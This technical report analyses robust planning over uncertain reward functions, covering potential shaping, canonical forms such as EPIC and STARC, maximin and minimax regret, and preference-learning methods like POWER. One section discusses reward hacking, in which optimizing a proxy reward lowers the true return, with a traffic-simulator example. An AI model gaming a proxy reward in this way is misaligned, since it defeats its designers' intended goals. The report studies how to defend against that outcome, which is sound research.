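Developers can also collect data that constrain the constants. Sun and colleagues propose asking people to compare responses to different prompts. If a person compares a response to x1 with a response to x2, the predicted choice depends on C(x1) − C(x2). Enough such comparisons would link all the prompts and leave only one free constant per reward model. That constant would still have to be fixed before taking a minimum over several models.

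Ratings can remove the last constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the error in predicting ratings into errors in the differences between responses to a prompt and the error in the prompt's average score. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training on both instead of on the differences alone raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points, but lowered accuracy at ranking responses within a prompt from 76.1 to 75.3 per cent. A rating scale gives every reward model the same zero and unit if people use it the same way. For models that represent different groups of annotators, a 3 from one group would have to mean the same as a 3 from another.

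## Worst cases over a ball of reward functions

An ensemble supplies a handful of candidate reward functions. A planner can also start from a single estimate and guard against every reward function within some distance of it. These reward functions form an uncertainty set. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game between the planner and an adversary who picks the reward function, as Regan and Boutilier did.

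The set of reward functions must be bounded, because shaping can lower returns by any amount. Over all shaped versions of a reward function, every policy's worst-case return is minus infinity.

A ball around the estimate doesn't contain every shaped version, so the minimum is finite, but it always contains some. Liu and colleagues prove this for any set that contains a small ball of radius ρ > 0 around one of its members. If a shaping term F has length ‖F‖ > 0, adding αF to that member moves it a distance of |α|‖F‖, so it stays inside the small ball as long as |α| is below ρ/‖F‖. All the reward functions along this line rank policies identically.

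### A penalty for concentrated visits

For a ball measured by the L2 norm, we can calculate the worst case exactly. Let d_π be the vector of a policy's discounted visit counts (or visitation frequencies), with one entry for each transition. The policy's return is the dot product of d_π and the rewards.

The adversary can add any change u with length at most ε to the estimated rewards, which changes the return by d_π·u. This is lowest when u points in the opposite direction to d_π and uses the whole budget, so u = −ε d_π/‖d_π‖. The worst case is therefore

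estimated return − ε‖d_π‖.

The adversary lowers rewards most on the transitions that the policy makes most often. Ten visits to a single transition give a visit-count vector of length 10, but one visit to each of ten transitions gives a length of only about 3.2. Planning for the worst reward function in the ball is therefore the same as ordinary planning with a penalty for concentrated visits. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) is named for this kind of penalty. "Non-rectangular" means that the adversary has one budget for all states instead of a separate budget for each.

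The shape of the set matters a lot. Suppose instead that each reward can fall by up to ε independently of the others. The adversary then lowers every reward by ε, and subtracting a constant in this way is potential shaping. In an endless task every policy loses ε/(1 − γ), so the robust policy is the best policy for the estimated reward function, however large ε is.

### The part of the visit counts that all policies share

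An adversary with an L2 budget also spends some of it this way. The discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, use this balance as a constraint that every policy's visit counts satisfy. Multiplying the balance for each state by its potential Φ(s) and adding up the results gives

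d_π·F = −E[Φ(s0)],

where F is the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The right-hand side is the familiar offset, which doesn't depend on the policy. All policies' visit vectors therefore have the same dot product with any given shaping term. This means that they also have the same projection onto the space of shaping terms. Call this shared part d_0, and call the rest e_π. The two parts are at right angles, so

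‖d_π‖ = √(‖d_0‖² + ‖e_π‖²).

The adversary's change to the reward splits in the same way. The part along d_0 uses a fraction ‖d_0‖²/‖d_π‖² of the squared budget and lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so only the part along e_π can affect which policy is better.

To stop this, we can replace every reward function in the ball with its minimal L2 form, which is its smallest shaped version. The adversary can then make only changes orthogonal to all shaping, and the penalty becomes ε‖e_π‖. This penalty rises faster with ‖e_π‖ than the original one because it no longer includes the constant ‖d_0‖. The planner is therefore less cautious with the raw ball than with the ball after shaping is removed.

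Most kinds of shaping account for none of the wasted budget. If the potential averages zero over the starting states, the offset is zero, so an adversary that calculates the exact worst case gains nothing from the shaping. It also gains nothing from S'-redistribution, so all the wasted budget goes in the single direction d_0.

### Two actions and a radius of 0.8

Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions with estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and ε is 0.8. If it chooses action 1 with probability p, its visit counts are p and 1 − p, and its worst case over the raw ball is

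p − 0.8√(p² + (1 − p)²).

As p rises, the first term grows at a rate of 1 and the penalty at a rate of at most 0.8, so the best policy always chooses action 1. Against this policy, the adversary lowers action 1's reward by 0.8. This equals lowering both rewards by 0.4 and moving another 0.4 from action 1 to action 2. The common shift uses half of the squared budget, and action 1 still has the higher reward, 0.2 compared with 0 for action 2.

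Now remove the common shift by subtracting the average of the two rewards. The estimates become 0.5 and −0.5, and the adversary can only lower one reward and raise the other by the same amount, which is at most 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. This is enough to put action 2 ahead. The worst case is now

0.5(2p − 1) − 0.57|2p − 1|,

which is zero at p = 1/2 and negative everywhere else. The robust policy chooses each action half of the time.

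Instead of averaging, we could remove the shift by subtracting one action's reward from both, so that this action always scores zero. The table gives the worst case for each of three policies under each method.

| Policy | Raw ball | Average set to 0 | Action 2 set to 0 | Action 1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Each action half of the time | −0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | −1.07 |
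| Always action 2 | −0.80 | −1.07 | 0 | −2.13 |

The candidates are the same in all four columns, apart from shaping. Action 1's lead over action 2 ranges from −0.13 to 2.13, so which action is better depends on the candidate. No policy can then beat a reference policy under every candidate, and the planner chooses whichever policy has its value set to zero by the canonical form. The 50/50 policy therefore results from centring as well as from removing the shift.

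It also looks too cautious. Action 1 can yield at most 0.13 less reward than action 2, while action 2 can yield up to 2.13 less than action 1. Minimax regret cancels the shift without a canonical form, and its policy takes action 1 about 94 per cent of the time.

The units of reward matter here too. If the estimated rewards were 2 and 0 and ε were still 0.8, the centred planner would always choose action 1.

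### Projecting the uncertainty set

Liu and colleagues propose replacing each reward function in an uncertainty set with one representative of its shaping class. In their example, two actions lead from one state to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs of rewards form a square. Setting action 2's reward to zero, or centring the two rewards, collapses the square to a line.

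They also prove that this projection leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, but the proof assumes that shaping has no offset. They justify this assumption by adding an extra starting state with zero potential. Whatever shaping then subtracts from later rewards, it adds back on the step out of the extra state. This rules out the common shift in the two-action example.

The theorem also fails in the paper's own illustration if only the two rewards count, because the projection changes which policies are robust. Over the square, every policy has a worst case of 0, because both rewards can be 0. After action 2's reward is set to zero, action 1's can be as low as −1, so only the policy that always chooses action 2 has a worst case of 0. After centring, only the 50/50 policy has a worst case of 0.

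Where the assumption does hold, an exact adversary gains nothing from shaping, so projecting the set can't change the solution. Liu and colleagues argue that projection still helps in practice because real adversaries estimate each update from a limited number of trajectories, and the noise makes them drift between equivalent reward functions instead of finding worse ones. In a small grid world with an L2 ball, a persistent share of the ordinary adversary's updates went in shaping directions. With projection, that share was near zero, and training reached a substantially higher worst-case return.

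In larger tasks, projecting every reward function that the adversary considers would take too much computation. The practical algorithm projects only the estimate and replaces the adversary with a bonus for randomness.

### Why a bonus for randomness acts as a worst case

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning maximizes a policy's return plus λ times its entropy. Entropy measures how random the policy's actions are, and designers usually reward it to encourage exploration. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) argue in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that maximizing this objective also solves a game against an adversary who chooses the reward function. The adversary can exploit a predictable policy more easily than a random one, just as a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat at rock-paper-scissors.

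A later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), describes the adversary's uncertainty set. Each state has a value equal to the logarithm of the sum, over actions, of exp(estimated reward − adversary's reward). The expected total of these values along the policy's trajectories must stay within a budget. The set therefore depends on the policy, unlike a ball or a fixed list of candidates, and the adversary can make larger changes where the policy goes most often.

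Liu and colleagues give the exact worst case over a set of this kind:

estimated return + λ × entropy − ε.

The budget ε lowers every policy's worst-case value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. In the proof, the adversary starts from the estimated rewards, raises those of actions the policy rarely takes, and then lowers the rewards of all actions in a state equally. A larger budget only increases this equal reduction. With estimated rewards of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the best policy chooses action 1 about 73 per cent of the time, whatever ε is. The policy's caution comes entirely from λ, which has to be set to suit the units of the rewards.

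The same formula holds if the bonus is the negative KL divergence from a reference policy, which measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the reference's. RLHF commonly uses this penalty to keep a language model close to its starting point.

Husain and colleagues extend the connection to any objective that is a concave function of the visit counts, including some forms of imitation learning. They prove that the resulting policy is optimal under the worst-case reward function. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the cases where they work out that reward function, including the entropy bonus, it has the form

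V(s) − γE[V(S')],

which is potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over next states. All policies tie under it, so every policy is optimal. Similarly, against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, every move does equally well. Players still have to mix their own moves to avoid being exploitable.

### What projection adds to training

The practical algorithm repeats two steps. It first collects trajectories from the current policy and trains a neural network to find the potential that makes the rewards as small as possible, measured the same way as in the definition of the uncertainty set. It then updates the policy on the shaped rewards plus the entropy or KL bonus, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

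Exact shaping adds a constant to every return and doesn't affect either bonus. This means the best policy is the same with and without projection, so any improvement has to come from easier learning.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated robotics tasks and two Atari games. Projection raised the average score on all eight, by 9 to 38 per cent with the entropy bonus and by 12 to 108 per cent with the KL bonus. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five training runs.

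| Task | Entropy bonus | Entropy bonus, projected | KL bonus | KL bonus, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,862 | 3,386 | 2,677 | 3,577 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | 1,583 | 3,288 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 373 | 418 |
| Pong | 14.4 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| Adroit Pen | 4,240 | 5,085 | 4,434 | 6,087 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in 4 of the 16 comparisons. All these scores use the tasks' original rewards, so they measure ordinary performance, not worst-case performance.

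In other tests, the researchers changed the rewards. They trained the walking robots with random reward shifts that could make moving backwards worthwhile, then scored the policies by the true reward. The projected version's score generally fell less as the shifts grew. For Walker2d with large shifts, it scored −188, compared with −260 for the ordinary version. Adding back a quarter, a half and three quarters of the removed shaping gave −197, −207 and −252, which is good evidence that the shaping itself was hurting training. But Walker2d scores around 3,000 when trained on the true reward, so all of these policies failed at the task.

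The choice of potential seems to matter less, as long as it isn't arbitrary. Choosing the potential that minimizes the L2 norm, instead of the set's own measure, gave −199, close to the main method's −188. A random potential gave −226, with a wide margin of error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their projection removes only shaping, so differences in scale and S'-redistribution remain in the set.

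### A robust method that subtracts a reference

Preference data leave each prompt's constant open, so they produce an uncertainty set with no natural limit on shaping. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, deal with this in a method called POWER. It chooses the policy π that maximizes the lowest value, over reward models r, of

L(r) + η(average r under π − average r under π' + β × weighted entropy of π).

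L(r) measures how badly r fits the preference data, so it penalizes the adversary for choosing a reward function that fits poorly. The weighted entropy can give less weight to longer responses. The policy π' is a fixed baseline.

POWER subtracts a baseline. Without it, the adversary could lower all the scores for a prompt by the same constant without making L(r) any worse, and the worst case would be minus infinity unless the scores had a lower limit. Subtracting the baseline cancels this constant. Rashidinejad and Tian give much the same reason for the baseline, and suggest using the preferred responses in the dataset for it.

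The final training objective has no adversary, and the subtraction becomes a term that raises the probability of the preferred responses. This term can prevent errors when the data contain many examples of a good option but only one of a bad option, which happened to win its comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case like this with three options, where several common methods have at least a 10 per cent chance of learning a clearly worse policy, however large the dataset is. One of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. POWER finds the best available policy in this case if the extra term has enough weight.

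The benchmark results don't show that the subtraction helps in general. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, POWER scored higher than DPO in three of four settings. But DPO's score fell in three of the four when a similar term for preferred responses was added, so POWER's advantage probably comes at least partly from its other changes.

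## What the cases share: does a canonical form fix the zero and the scale?

POWER subtracts the average reward of baseline responses, BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's return, and the planner in inverse reward design subtracts the reward for its training behaviour. Researchers had to supply each of these reference points before taking a worst case over reward functions. Researchers who measure distances between reward functions seem not to need one. They use a formula to remove shaping, which gives a canonical form, and then divide by a norm to remove the scale. A planner could do the same to every candidate reward function and then take the minimum.

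### The argument for standardizing first

Let s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)) be the standardized version of a reward function R, where c is a canonical form of the kind STARC requires and n is a norm. The equivalent versions of R have the form λR + F, where λ is positive and F consists of shaping and S'-redistribution. Because c is linear and maps F to zero, c(λR + F) = λc(R), and dividing by the norm removes λ. So s takes the same value on every equivalent version of R, and the standardized returns and the maximin policy don't depend on which version of each candidate is used.

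That solves the problem in the first maximin example, where shaping R2 could make the planner choose any of the three options. VAL with a policy that picks options at random turns every version of R2 into −5.67, 1.33 and 4.33 for a, b and c, and turns R1 into 4.33, 1.33 and −5.67. Both have a range of 10, so the lowest standardized returns are −0.57, 0.13 and −0.57, and maximin picks b. Adding a potential, by accident or on purpose, no longer changes the plan.

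The standardized returns also use only the rankings and the environment. If the data can identify only rankings, this looks like the right amount of information to use. Gleave and colleagues similarly suggest that, when the true reward function is unknown, one can cluster a collection of learned reward functions by distance and put more trust in the larger clusters, because several methods arrived at similar results.

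The papers that introduced EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC present canonical forms as tools for comparing reward functions. None of them appears to recommend or reject taking a worst case over reward functions in canonical form. A search found no other paper that does either, though a longer search might. The derivations and worked examples below are this report's own unless a source is named.

### The nearest existing method

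The closest thing to a proposal comes from research on reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if its rewards correlate with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. In one example, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow in a traffic simulator. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but it can stop being one when an agent optimizes it.

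Computing the correlation involves subtracting each reward function's mean under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues' robust method against reward hacking builds on this definition and standardizes its candidate reward functions the same way.

Subtracting the mean gives the base policy a return of zero, as VAL does when it uses the base policy. But the standard deviation is not a canonical unit, because shaping changes it. In the two-state example for EPIC, the rewards were 1 for moving from x to y and 0 for returning, and shaping changed them to −1 and 1. Under a base policy that alternates between the two states, this doubles the standard deviation, so dividing by it halves the differences between policies' returns. The correlation between the two versions is −1, so neither would count as a reasonable proxy for the other, although they rank all policies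 alike. Putting both into a canonical form first would avoid these problems by making them identical.

### The constant that a canonical form subtracts

A STARC canonical form changes a reward function only by shaping and S'-redistribution. So for each reward function R there is a number k(R) such that, for every policy π,

J_c(π) = J(π) − k(R),

where J_c is the return under c(R). Canonicalizing a list of candidates therefore subtracts one constant from each, just as the planner in inverse reward design does with its c_i.

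Since c is linear, the constant k(R) must be a weighted sum of the rewards, with one weight for each transition. Since c also removes shaping, applying these weights to a shaping term must give −E[Φ(s0)], as a policy's visit counts do. The total weight on transitions out of a state therefore equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted total weight on transitions into it, which is also true of visit counts. In effect, every linear canonical form subtracts the return of some reference behaviour.

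With VAL, the reference is the policy π0 the user picked, so k(R) is J(π0). With the smallest L2 version, the reference is d_0, the part of the visit counts that all policies share. Some entries of d_0 can be negative, although no policy's visit counts can be. A candidate that rewards only a transition with a negative entry would therefore give every policy a canonical return above zero, and one that only penalizes that transition would give every policy a canonical return below zero.

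STARC's definition doesn't specify which reference to use. A proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on the fact that shaping can put the zero anywhere. When Skalse and colleagues explain how to compute a STARC metric using the Pearson distance, they move the zero by subtracting the mean canonical reward over a distribution of transitions, and they point out that the result is still a valid canonical form. Subtracting the same amount at every step doesn't affect the metric's guarantees, but it shifts every return and could easily change a maximin choice.

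The explanation of STARC also leaves the choice of zero open. It compares STARC to representing someone's preferences over a finite set of choices by a utility function, where one can require that U(c0) = 0 for some choice c0 and that the vector of utilities has length 1. Any c0 works if the aim is to give each set of preferences a single utility function, but the choice of c0 matters to a planner who compares several people's utilities.

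*Calculus on MDPs* compares choosing a canonical reward to gauge fixing in physics, with potential shaping as the gauge transformation. Physicists choose one of many equivalent descriptions to make a calculation easier, and the choice must not change the physical predictions. Similarly, the choice of canonical form doesn't change which policies are optimal for a single reward function, but it can change which policy is maximin over a set of them.

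### Three references and three choices

In the three-option example, a user of VAL can set any option's return to zero. All the forms in the table satisfy STARC's definition, and the range is 10 in every case, so dividing by it doesn't affect the choice.

| Policy with a return of zero | a, b, c under R1 | a, b, c under R2 | Lowest return | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0, −3, −10 | 0, 7, 10 | 0, −3, −10 | a |
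| Always b | 3, 0, −7 | −7, 0, 3 | −7, 0, −7 | b |
| Always c | 10, 7, 0 | −10, −3, 0 | −10, −3, 0 | c |
| Random | 4.33, 1.33, −5.67 | −5.67, 1.33, 4.33 | −5.67, 1.33, −5.67 | b |

The first three rows follow from the rule that a planner switches from its reference policy only to one that is better under every candidate reward function. No policy, randomized or not, beats a, b or c under both R1 and R2, so the planner chooses whichever option the user sets to zero. After canonicalization, the designer can no longer change the planner's choice through Φ, but the user still can through π0.

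Although b beats the random policy under both candidates, that policy is less neutral than it looks, because its return depends on how the designer counts actions. Suppose the agent's controls have one button for a, one for b and nine that all do c. The extra buttons give the agent nothing new to do, but a policy that presses buttons at random now has a return of 17/11 under R1 and 97/11 under R2. After subtracting these, the lowest returns of a, b and c are about −8.8, −1.8 and −1.5, so maximin picks c.

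*Calculus on MDPs* raises a similar concern about the weights in its divergence-free form. In a continuous environment, which weights count as uniform depends on how the designer parameterizes the states and actions, although equal weights may seem canonical when there are finitely many of both. The paper therefore makes the weights an explicit part of the definition, so that nobody overlooks the choice.

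### EPIC's reference is an agent that teleports

EPIC's formula adds shaping with potential m, the mean reward for leaving a state, and subtracts γM at every step, where M is the average of m. Together these lower every return by

k(R) = E[R(s0, A, S')] + γ/(1 − γ) · E[R(S, A, S')].

This is the return of an imaginary agent that begins in an ordinary starting state. It takes random actions forever, each time moving to a state drawn at random from D_S, even if the real environment wouldn't allow that move. The first term is its expected reward for the first step, and the second is the discounted sum of its expected rewards for all later steps.

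EPIC is VAL with this imaginary agent as its reference, except that EPIC does not average over next states. In a world where every action leads to a random state, the value of state s is V(s) = m(s) + γM/(1 − γ). Substituting this into R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s') gives R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM, which is EPIC's canonical reward.

This zero stays the same if the dynamics change, which is one advantage. Its disadvantage for a planner is that it depends on rewards for transitions that never happen. Take the three-option example with γ = 0.99, and suppose each option's reward depends only on the action, not on the next state. The four states are the starting state and one absorbing state for each option. With uniform sampling, EPIC subtracts the same constant from R1 and R2, so maximin picks b.

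Now suppose that R2 is a neural network and that, for any action, it outputs 2 instead of 0 for a jump from a's absorbing state to b's. This is one of 16 pairs of states, so M rises by 2/16 = 0.125 and k rises by 99 × 0.125, or about 12.4. All the canonical returns under R2 fall by about 12.4, and maximin picks c. The returns in the actual environment don't change, because the agent can't make the jump.

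The same error could have the opposite sign in another network, or be absent. So candidates that rank all policies the same way in the actual environment can still have different zeros under EPIC. DARD has no k(R), because its last term can change the ranking of policies instead of shifting all returns equally.

### Four options and a choice of norm

Fixing the reference policy still does not determine the unit of reward. In a one-step task with four options, u, v, w and z, using VAL with a random policy makes the rewards under each candidate average zero.

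| Candidate | u | v | w | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 7 | −11 | 0 |
| R2 | 7 | 3 | −5 | −5 |

Both candidates rank w and z below u and v, so the planner only has to choose between u and v. The next table shows each candidate divided by its size under each of four norms, all of which STARC permits.

| Norm | Size of R1 | Size of R2 | Lowest return of u | Lowest return of v | Best single option | Share of u in the best mix |
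|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 22 | 20 | 0.182 | 0.150 | u | 50% |
| L2 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 0.293 | 0.289 | u | 37% |
| Range of returns | 18 | 12 | 0.222 | 0.250 | v | 28% |
| L∞ | 11 | 7 | 0.364 | 0.429 | v | 25% |

The lowest return of u always comes from R1, and the lowest return of v from R2. Option u is therefore better if 4 divided by the size of R1 exceeds 3 divided by the size of R2, that is, when R2 is more than 0.75 times as large as R1. R2 is 0.76 times as large as R1 under the L2 norm and 0.67 times as large under the range, so u is better under the L2 norm and v is better under the range.

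The norms give different results because the bad options affect them differently. The range depends only on the best and worst options, while L2 depends on all four. So the rewards for w and z, which no sensible planner would choose, affect the choice between u and v.

They also affect the zero. If z becomes unavailable, a random choice among the remaining three options has an average reward of 0 under R1 and 1.67 under R2. Subtracting these averages leaves u with 4 under R1 and 5.33 under R2, and v with 7 and 1.33. The ranges are still 18 and 12, so the lowest standardized returns are 0.222 for u and 0.111 for v. Removing z, which has a lower reward than u and v under both R1 and R2, therefore switches the choice from v to u.

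When the zero is the best available return, as in minimax regret, the planner chooses u under all four norms. The regret of u is 3 under R1 and the regret of v is 4 under R2, so the planner would choose v only if R2's norm were more than a third larger than R1's. The choice of zero therefore affects how much the unit matters, even after canonicalization.

### Why agreement up to a constant factor isn't enough

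The choice of norm matters little for measuring distances. STARC metrics are unique up to constant factors, so two reward functions that are very close under one STARC metric are close under all of them.

Maximin, by contrast, compares the size of a return under R1 with that of a return under R2, such as 0.293 with 0.289 in the L2 row. Changing the norm can multiply the two returns by different factors, and any difference between the factors may reverse a close comparison. A theorem that allows constants of any size can't rule this out. In the four-option example, changing the relative size of the two candidates by an eighth was enough to reverse the comparison.

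When all the candidates are close together, the distances between them limit how much the maximin policy can lose under any one of them. Suppose the planner uses the range of returns both as the norm and as the final distance, and no two candidates are more than δ apart. Any policy's standardized returns under two candidates then differ by at most δ, because the difference is zero for the reference policy and its range across policies is at most δ. The best policy for candidate j therefore has a lowest standardized return, over all the candidates, at most δ below its return under j. The maximin policy's lowest return is at least as high, so under j it falls short of the best policy's return by at most δ, as a fraction of j's range. This holds for every j and any reference policy.

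But a planner who picked one candidate arbitrarily and maximized it would have the same guarantee, because that is what soundness means, with a constant of 1 for this metric. The distances therefore make the choice of zero harmless only when the planner did not need maximin. In the three-option example, the distance between R1 and R2 is 2, the largest possible, and the bound is trivial because no policy can lose more than the whole range.

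### Where each method gets its zero and scale

The planning methods make the same two choices, though often in different steps.

| Method | What it removes | Zero | Scale | What it must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | Return of an agent that lands in random states | Standard deviation of canonical rewards | Sampling distributions, and rewards for impossible transitions |
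| DARD | Shaping and scale | No common shift, since the ranking can change | Standard deviation of transformed rewards | A transition model |
| SRRD | Scale, and most shaping | No guaranteed common shift in a sparse sample | Standard deviation of transformed rewards | A sample of transitions with rewards |
| Divergence-free form | Shaping | Return of the visit counts that all policies share | Original unit | Allowed transitions and their weights |
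| STARC with VAL | Shaping, S'-redistribution and scale | Return of a chosen policy | A chosen norm | Samples of next states, and the policy's value under each candidate |
| Minimax regret | Offsets | Best achievable return | Original unit | The best policy for each candidate |
| Inverse reward design | Offsets | Training feature counts, in the best variant | Size of the sampled weights | The training environment |
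| BROIL with baseline regret | Offsets | Demonstrator's return | Weight vectors of length 1 | Demonstrations and transition probabilities |
| Centred reward-model ensemble | A constant for each prompt | Average of the compared responses | Consistency of people's choices | Comparisons for each prompt |
| Worst case over correlated proxies | Mean and spread under a base policy | Base policy's return | Standard deviation of rewards under the base policy | The base policy and a correlation |

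The methods at the top of the table remove the most information and were built to measure distances. Those further down were built for planning, and most keep a unit derived from, for example, people's choices or the designer's own weights. Standardizing these rewards would discard that unit even when it is meaningful.

### Can the purpose choose the form?

A defender of canonical forms can reply that every measurement needs conventions, and that the task often makes one convention better than the others. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, a good example from outside planning, chooses what to remove based on what the result is for. It picks the shaped version that is easiest for people to understand, and deliberately leaves the scale alone because its plots can display rewards of any size.

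This is a strong reply for the zero. A company with a policy already in use, or a developer with a working language model, has a practical reason to ask whether a new policy might be worse than the current one. Laidlaw and colleagues argue similarly that the base policy already determines which proxies are reasonable, so it is also a natural threshold for saying when optimization has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expected the best reference point to depend on the situation. VAL suits this reasoning because the user has to name a policy. EPIC doesn't, because its reference point is an agent that teleports, and users rarely need a robot to outperform such an agent.

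The planner pays for such a zero by rarely leaving the reference policy. The method of Liu and colleagues shows how high the price can be. Let g be a policy's average reward under the standardized proxy, and let χ measure how far its visits depart from the base policy's. (χ² is the average, over the base policy's visits, of the squared difference between the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies and 1.) The gain g can never exceed χ. If r is the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward, rearranging their objective shows that a policy beats the base policy in the worst case only if

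g > √(1 − r²) · χ.

In their experiments, r ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. A policy needs at least 44 per cent of the largest gain that its departure from the base policy could bring when r is 0.9, and at least 95 per cent when r is 0.3.

The reply is weaker for the scale. Fairness is probably the best argument for a particular unit. In the MaxMin-RLHF example, the planner favoured group B because that group's fitted rewards were closer together. If we divide each group's rewards by their range, each group has 1 to gain and the planner chooses each response half of the time, so no group gains influence by answering more or less consistently.

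An extension of this idea shifts and scales each candidate so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. Maximin then becomes minimax regret, with regret measured as a fraction of the range between the worst and best returns. This normalization needs no reference policy, and duplicate buttons don't affect it. It falls outside STARC's definition because it isn't linear, though that matters little for planning. In the three-option example, the best returns under R1 and R2 are both 10, but the best return under their sum is 14 rather than 20.

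A more serious problem is that equal ranges give a nearly indifferent candidate as much influence as any other. Add a third candidate to the three-option example, with rewards of 0, 0 and 0.001 for a, b and c. Minimax regret in the original units still picks b, because regret under the new candidate is at most 0.001. After rescaling each candidate to run from 0 to 1, the new rewards become 0, 0 and 1, and the best policy chooses a and c with equal probability and never chooses b. If the 0.001 were exactly 0, all policies would tie under the third candidate and the planner would go back to b. An estimation error of 0.001 can therefore switch the plan from b to a policy that never chooses b. Equal influence may justify this sensitivity when the candidates represent different people, but when they are guesses about one person's wishes, it is hard to see why a near-tie should count as much as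 a disaster.

Another option is to set the zero and the unit with two fixed points, as a thermometer does with the freezing and boiling of water. A planner could choose two policies that every candidate ranks in the same order and give them scores of 0 and 1. In the four-option example, both candidates rank u and v above z. If z scores 0 and u scores 1, then v scores 1.75 under R1 and 0.67 under R2, so the planner chooses u. If z scores 0 and v scores 1, then u scores 0.57 under R1 and 1.5 under R2, so the planner chooses v. Because the upper fixed point has the same score under every candidate, the planner rejects it only for a policy that is better under all of them, which makes it a new reference policy. The fixed points work better as a measure if they are not among the options being compared, like the quantities in Regan and Boutilier's questions to users or the levels of a rating scale.

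Some worst-case guarantees need neither convention because they are weaker. Training on a proxy may raise the true return at first and later lower it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes early-stopping methods that provably avoid the decline if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change its angle to another, and shifting the zero doesn't change whether a return has gone up or down. But the user has to supply θ, and if the true angle is larger, the policy may be as bad as one trained without early stopping. The guarantee also covers only whether the true return falls, so it doesn't help a planner choose between u and v, which both improve on the random policy under both candidates.
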